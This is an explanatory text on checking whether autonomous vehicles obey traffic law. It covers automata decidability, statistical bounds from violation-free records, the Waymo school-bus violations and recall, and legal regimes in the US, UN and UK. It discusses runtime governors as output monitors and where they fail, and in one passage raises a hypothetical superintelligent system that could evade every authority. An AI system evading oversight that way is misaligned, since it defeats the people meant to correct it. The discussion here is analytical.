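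For a network with a few numerical inputs, such as speed and distance, an observer can state a requirement for the whole range of inputs. This is much harder for camera images, because nobody has a formal definition of, say, all the images that show a school bus. Researchers therefore often prove only that the network will still recognise the bus in a particular photograph if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. That proof does not cover a photograph of the same bus from another angle.

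A robot also uses its network repeatedly, and each action affects what it senses next. A proof about one use of the network therefore doesn't cover a whole journey. The observer has to track the range of possible positions and speeds from cycle to cycle, and small errors in the bounds can grow until the bounds are useless.

Melo and colleagues suggest avoiding much of this work by checking each of the network's outputs and replacing any that are unacceptable. This check is in effect a governor, so it works even if nobody can analyse the network that chooses the actions, but it doesn't work if the network that processes the camera images fails to detect the bus.

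### Braking and other continuous changes

The position and speed of a real vehicle change continuously, so a finite automaton can describe them only approximately. A *hybrid automaton* combines a finite number of modes, such as "driving" and "braking", with equations for how quantities like speed change in each mode and conditions for switching between modes. The observer wants to know whether the automaton can reach a forbidden state, such as being beside a stopped school bus while still moving.

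No algorithm can answer this for all hybrid automata. A single continuous quantity can store any whole number n, for example as a distance of 1/2ⁿ metres. Halving the distance adds one to n, and doubling it subtracts one. Two such counters are enough to imitate any Turing machine, so an algorithm for this question would solve the halting problem.

The construction needs unlimited precision. After 33 halvings, one metre is about the width of an atom, and no vehicle can control its position that accurately. The proof is therefore a poor guide to how hard real vehicles are to verify, but an observer who models a vehicle with exact equations still has no general method for checking that model.

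The question is decidable for *timed automata*, in which the only continuous quantities are clocks. All clocks run at the same speed, and the automaton can only reset them to zero or compare them with whole numbers. Suppose the law gives a vehicle three seconds to stop after a bus switches on its lights. The clock can have infinitely many readings, but the observer needs to distinguish only eight cases: exactly 0, 1, 2 or 3 seconds, the three intervals between these values, and anything above 3. The observer can therefore turn the timed automaton into a finite one and check it for violations as before.

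The question is also decidable for *initialised rectangular automata*. In these, each quantity changes at a rate between two fixed bounds, and whenever the bounds change, the quantity must take a new value that doesn't depend on the old one. Most vehicles don't fit this description, because when a vehicle starts to brake, its distance from the bus shrinks more slowly but doesn't jump to a new value.

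An observer can still prove useful things about a particular vehicle outside these classes. Suppose it is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and its brakes slow it by at least 5 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, it stops within

13.9² / (2 × 5) ≈ 19.3 metres.

The vehicle will therefore stop in time for a bus 25 metres ahead, even if the exact strength of its brakes is unknown. Verification tools apply the same idea to more complicated motion by calculating a region that contains every state the vehicle could reach, and perhaps some that it couldn't. If the region contains no forbidden state, the vehicle is safe. Otherwise, the observer can't tell whether it is safe and needs a more precise calculation.

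On a wet road, the same vehicle might decelerate at only 3 m/s². It would need about 32 metres of braking distance and would not stop in time. The proof is still valid for 5 m/s², but someone has to measure how well the vehicle actually brakes on different roads.

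## Certifying on evidence instead of proof

Evidence about a vehicle can include measurements of its brakes and a record of how it has behaved near school buses. A monitor can never confirm from such a record that the vehicle will always obey a prohibition. But a long record without violations puts a probable upper limit on how often they happen, and an observer who can't get a proof may decide that this is enough.

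### What a clean record supports

Suppose the delivery vehicle has met n stopped school buses and waited for every one. Let p be the probability that it passes a stopped bus in any one encounter. If p is the same each time and the encounters are independent, the chance that it waits all n times is (1 − p)ⁿ.

A high value of p would make a clean record very unlikely. The usual convention is to reject every p for which the chance of a clean record is below 5%. The highest value that remains is the 95% upper bound, and it solves the equation

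(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 1,000 clean encounters, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the vehicle would illegally pass about 300 buses in its next 100,000 encounters. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the observer needs 3 million clean encounters. A single violation in n encounters raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

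The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many tests. It isn't the probability that this vehicle's rate is below 0.3%. To calculate that probability, an observer has to assume how likely each rate was before the test, and the result can depend heavily on that assumption.

Imagine two observers with the same record of 1,000 clean encounters. The first began by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For this observer, the probability that the next m encounters will also be clean is

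(n + 1) / (n + m + 1),

which is about 1% for the next 100,000. The second observer began with a 50% chance that the vehicle never breaks the rule, and spread the other 50% evenly over all the rates. After the same record, this observer is 99.9% sure that the vehicle never breaks it.

Both observers calculated correctly. The second observer's confidence comes mostly from the initial 50%, which needs its own justification, such as knowledge of how the manufacturer built the vehicle.

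### What the bound assumes

The vehicle that stops waiting for buses after 10,000 deliveries shows what can go wrong when p changes. If it meets one bus per delivery, an observer who checks the record after 9,000 deliveries will calculate a bound of 0.03%, but the true rate is 100% from delivery 10,001 onwards.

Encounters may also not be independent. A vehicle on a fixed route might meet the same 50 buses at the same 50 stops, 20 times each. If it always reacts to a given bus in the same way, the 1,000 encounters contain only 50 independent tests, and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

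Future encounters also have to resemble the past ones. A robot's record on dry summer mornings in one city is weak evidence of how it will behave in sleet, or in a city where the buses have different lights.

Finally, the software must stay the same. Strictly speaking, the observer has to start again from n = 0 after an update. The observer could keep the old record by assuming that the update doesn't affect how the vehicle behaves near buses, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether that's true.

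### Waymo's robotaxis and the school buses

Real vehicles have broken the school-bus rule in this way. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi met a school bus that was letting children off, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, past the stop arm.

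The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July and was adding about two million a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on its buses to catch drivers who pass them illegally. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo taxi. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district found Waymo's violations only after the Atlanta incident prompted it to review its footage.

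By 20 November, the Austin school district had counted 19 violations by Waymo's taxis since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. The district told Waymo in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that one taxi drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its taxis off the streets during school-bus hours until it could "guarantee its vehicles will comply with the law". The district later told reporters that Waymo had not done so.

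Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA in December, explains the fault. The software had features to keep a taxi from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software could classify a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the taxi drive on to get out of the way.

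Waymo detected an event of this kind through its own monitoring on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles so that getting out of another vehicle's way no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. The December recall was a formality because these vehicles already had the update.

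The report attributes 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin district counted 19 violations up to 14 November, so at least seven violations were not among the 12. Either they had another cause or Waymo had not linked them to the fault.

### After the update

Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. The district took this as evidence that the updates weren't working. But according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the district's footage ended on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the new software. Some or all of the five taxis may still have been running the old version.

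The later violations are harder to explain away. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after Waymo had declared the update complete. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that the count in Austin had risen to 23 by late January. That was four more in ten weeks, so the weekly rate had fallen considerably, even allowing for the school holidays, but not to zero. Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025.

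One of the Austin incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them.) On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children on a road with no central divider. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

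A school-bus governor would have prevented the violations that Waymo describes in its recall report, because those taxis had recognised the bus and were yielding to it. But it might not have helped on 12 January, because if the governor had accepted the assistant's answer, it would have recorded the situation as "clear" and let the taxi go.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update was an adequate remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

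### How much the Waymo record can show

To turn these counts into a rate, an observer needs to know how many stopped school buses the taxis encountered. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief as citing "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the exact number of encounters for each vehicle and the software version running in each incident.

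If there were, for illustration, 3,000 encounters a week nationwide, the 1.5 weekly violations in Austin alone would amount to one in every 2,000 encounters. Software with this violation rate has a 61% chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without a violation, so a regulator who required 1,000 clean encounters before each release would probably have approved it.

At the same pace, the fleet would collect 3,000 encounters in a week, enough to lower the bound to 0.1% if none involved a violation. Reaching a bound of one in a million would take 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, during which nobody could change the software. Waymo's taxis had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but with earlier versions of the software. The August release changed how the system predicted other road users, and few people would have guessed that this could make a taxi drive past a school bus.

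Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but a taxi that illegally passes a bus without a camera may never get one. If a violation leads to a citation with probability d, the upper bound on the violation rate after n encounters without a citation is about 3/(nd). For example, if there were 30,000 encounters and one violation in five led to a citation, the bound would be 0.05%, compared with 0.01% if every violation did.

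Waymo also says that its taxis behave better around school buses than human drivers do, noting that the Austin district used to record more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year. That number is far larger than 23, but there are also far more human drivers. A fair comparison requires knowing how often each group encounters school buses. Even if Waymo is right, doing better than human drivers doesn't show that its taxis always obey the law.

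### What the law requires of automated vehicles

American federal law doesn't require a manufacturer to get a vehicle approved before selling or using it. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards, as it did with Waymo. The following three legal systems require more in advance, but none requires proof that the vehicle will always obey the law.

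**United Nations rules.** Many countries in Europe and elsewhere, though not the United States, apply vehicle regulations agreed at the United Nations. Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates, which appears to be the absolute requirement L_R ⊆ L_P. But the approval authority checks this by auditing the manufacturer's safety documents and procedures and running a limited number of tests. The manufacturer must then monitor the cars in use and report serious incidents.

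The same UN forum has since drafted a regulation for automated driving systems in general, which reached the final stage of adoption in 2026. It requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence can include a formal proof about one component, alongside simulations, road tests and data from vehicles in service.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving in Great Britain only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a human in control. The Act counts a vehicle as travelling legally if it has an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic offence. A vehicle with a small chance of illegally passing a school bus can meet this test, although it doesn't satisfy the rule in the sense used in the impossibility theorems.

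The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. It leaves the safety standard to a statement of principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes responsibility for each authorised vehicle, and the government can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle keeps breaking the law. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, and under an earlier Act of 2018 the insurer compensates anyone it injures. The system combines assessment in advance with monitoring and liability afterwards. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations, which the government said in 2025 it aimed to have fully in place in the second half of 2027.

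**California's notices of non-compliance.** A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, under a law passed in 2024, officers in California can instead issue a notice of non-compliance to the car's manufacturer. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants permits for driverless cars, also learns from the notices how the cars behave on the road, and can then restrict or suspend a permit. This is a form of monitoring, and it covers only violations that someone has seen. An absence of notices, like any other clean log, therefore does not prove that a car always obeys the law. California also requires a permit before the cars may carry passengers without a driver, and the manufacturer has to submit evidence that the cars are safe to get one.

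### Brennan's argument that the law does not fill the gap

Brennan (2023), in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, doubts that legal rules can fill the gap if no algorithm can certify every vehicle. Brennan argues from the halting problem that no developer or regulator has a procedure for determining in advance whether any given AI system will always conform to an ethical norm. For robots, getting from the halting problem to this conclusion requires the constructions of van Leeuwen and Wiedermann. Brennan accepts that compliance is decidable for some systems and some inputs, then asks whether the legal system can deal with the rest.

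Brennan considers the prospects so far "not positive", for several reasons. It is unclear which legal rules should determine who is liable when an AI system does harm, and how those rules would work in a concrete case. Current legal proposals may also fail to meet an ethical norm that people want AI systems to follow, that decisions should be explicable. And the law might have no effect on a superintelligent AI system that no ethical norms restrained.

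The Waymo case gives some support to the first of these objections. On 12 January, the taxi's software sent the right question to a remote assistant in another state, the assistant gave the wrong answer, and the software acted on it. One could blame the assistant, the people who designed the question, or the company that let a taxi proceed on a one-word answer.

But the city of Austin did not have to decide between them, because its ordinance sends the notice of a violation to the vehicle's registered owner, which is Waymo. A legislature can settle who is liable without knowing exactly why a vehicle acted as it did. The British Act similarly requires a responsible company for every authorised vehicle. This makes liability predictable, but a fine may still be too small to change the company's behaviour.

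### The case for treating vehicles as the law treats people

Nobody can prove that a human driver will always obey the law either. An examiner who passes a candidate after a short driving test isn't claiming that the candidate will never commit a violation. The state relies on the threat of penalties, on insurance for those who get hurt, and on its power to take the licence away. On this view, undecidability doesn't create a new legal gap, because the law never depended on such proofs.

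In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue that AI agents themselves should have legal duties about as broad as those of humans, and that the law should require developers to design agents to satisfy these duties rigorously. This combines the traditional approach with a design requirement that the law can't impose on humans.

The comparison with human drivers has limits, because a careless driver is usually an isolated problem, while a software fault can affect a whole fleet. The August release put the same fault into more than 3,000 taxis, and would have put it into a million if the fleet had been that large. But a correction also reaches every vehicle within days, whereas the Austin district has to change the habits of its human drivers one at a time.

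A fine may deter a person directly, but it changes how an autonomous taxi drives only if the company changes the software. The regulator therefore has a reason to examine the company's procedures, including how it tests updates and how quickly it responds to violations. An auditor can check these procedures without solving the halting problem.

Brennan's worry about superintelligence is harder to answer this way. Penalties and compensation come after the event, so they require someone who will still be there to pay and a harm that money can repair. A taxi company that dents a car meets both conditions, but a system that could evade every authority would not, so the analogy with ordinary drivers gives no reason for confidence in that case.

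Brennan is right that legal rules do not overcome the limits set by the theorems. A court that orders a company to pay for an accident has not determined whether the vehicle satisfies P. The British test avoids those limits by requiring only that the risk be acceptably low, a weaker claim that evidence can support.

### Building a robot so that outsiders can check it

Regulators and courts often have to rely on a company's own account of what its software did. NHTSA, for example, asked Waymo which version was running in each incident and why the system had acted as it did. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and other computer scientists and lawyers proposed a way to reduce this reliance. They wrote about automated decisions such as visa lotteries and the selection of tax returns for audit. They wanted outsiders to be able to check that every decision followed the same announced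 procedure, a property they called *procedural regularity*.

Publishing the program isn't enough for this purpose, they argue, because a reader can't tell whether the published program is the one that made the decision. It isn't always necessary either. Applied to a robotaxi, their method would work roughly as follows:

1. Before the software goes into use, the company publishes a *cryptographic commitment* to it. This is a short string of characters that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the program from it, but the company can't later claim that it had committed to a different program.
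2. For each decision, the taxi records a commitment to the sensor data and to the action it took.
3. If someone questions a decision, the company produces a *zero-knowledge proof* that the committed program, given the committed data, yields the recorded action. An observer can check this proof without seeing the program or the data.

If the program makes random choices, the company must also fix in advance how it will generate the random numbers, so that it cannot keep drawing until it gets a result it likes.

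The observer can then verify a claim about a particular decision, but not about future runs. The manufacturer has to build in the commitments from the start, because they can't be added to a decision a taxi has already made.

Procedural regularity doesn't imply that the procedure is lawful. A taxi running the August release that drove past a school bus was following its program exactly, and a proof of this kind would have confirmed that. The proof also can't show that a camera was dirty or that a remote assistant gave a false answer. Producing such proofs for every decision made by the large neural networks in a modern taxi would take a great deal of computation.

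The method is more useful if the announced procedure includes a small component whose effect the observer already understands. Suppose the company commits to software in which every command to the motors passes through the school-bus governor. It would then have to prove only that the governor received the recorded situation and the proposed action, and that the motors received its output. The governor's calculation is tiny, so the proof would take little computation, and the network that proposed the action could stay secret. An observer would still need physical evidence that the motors have no other source of commands, for instance from inspecting the wiring.
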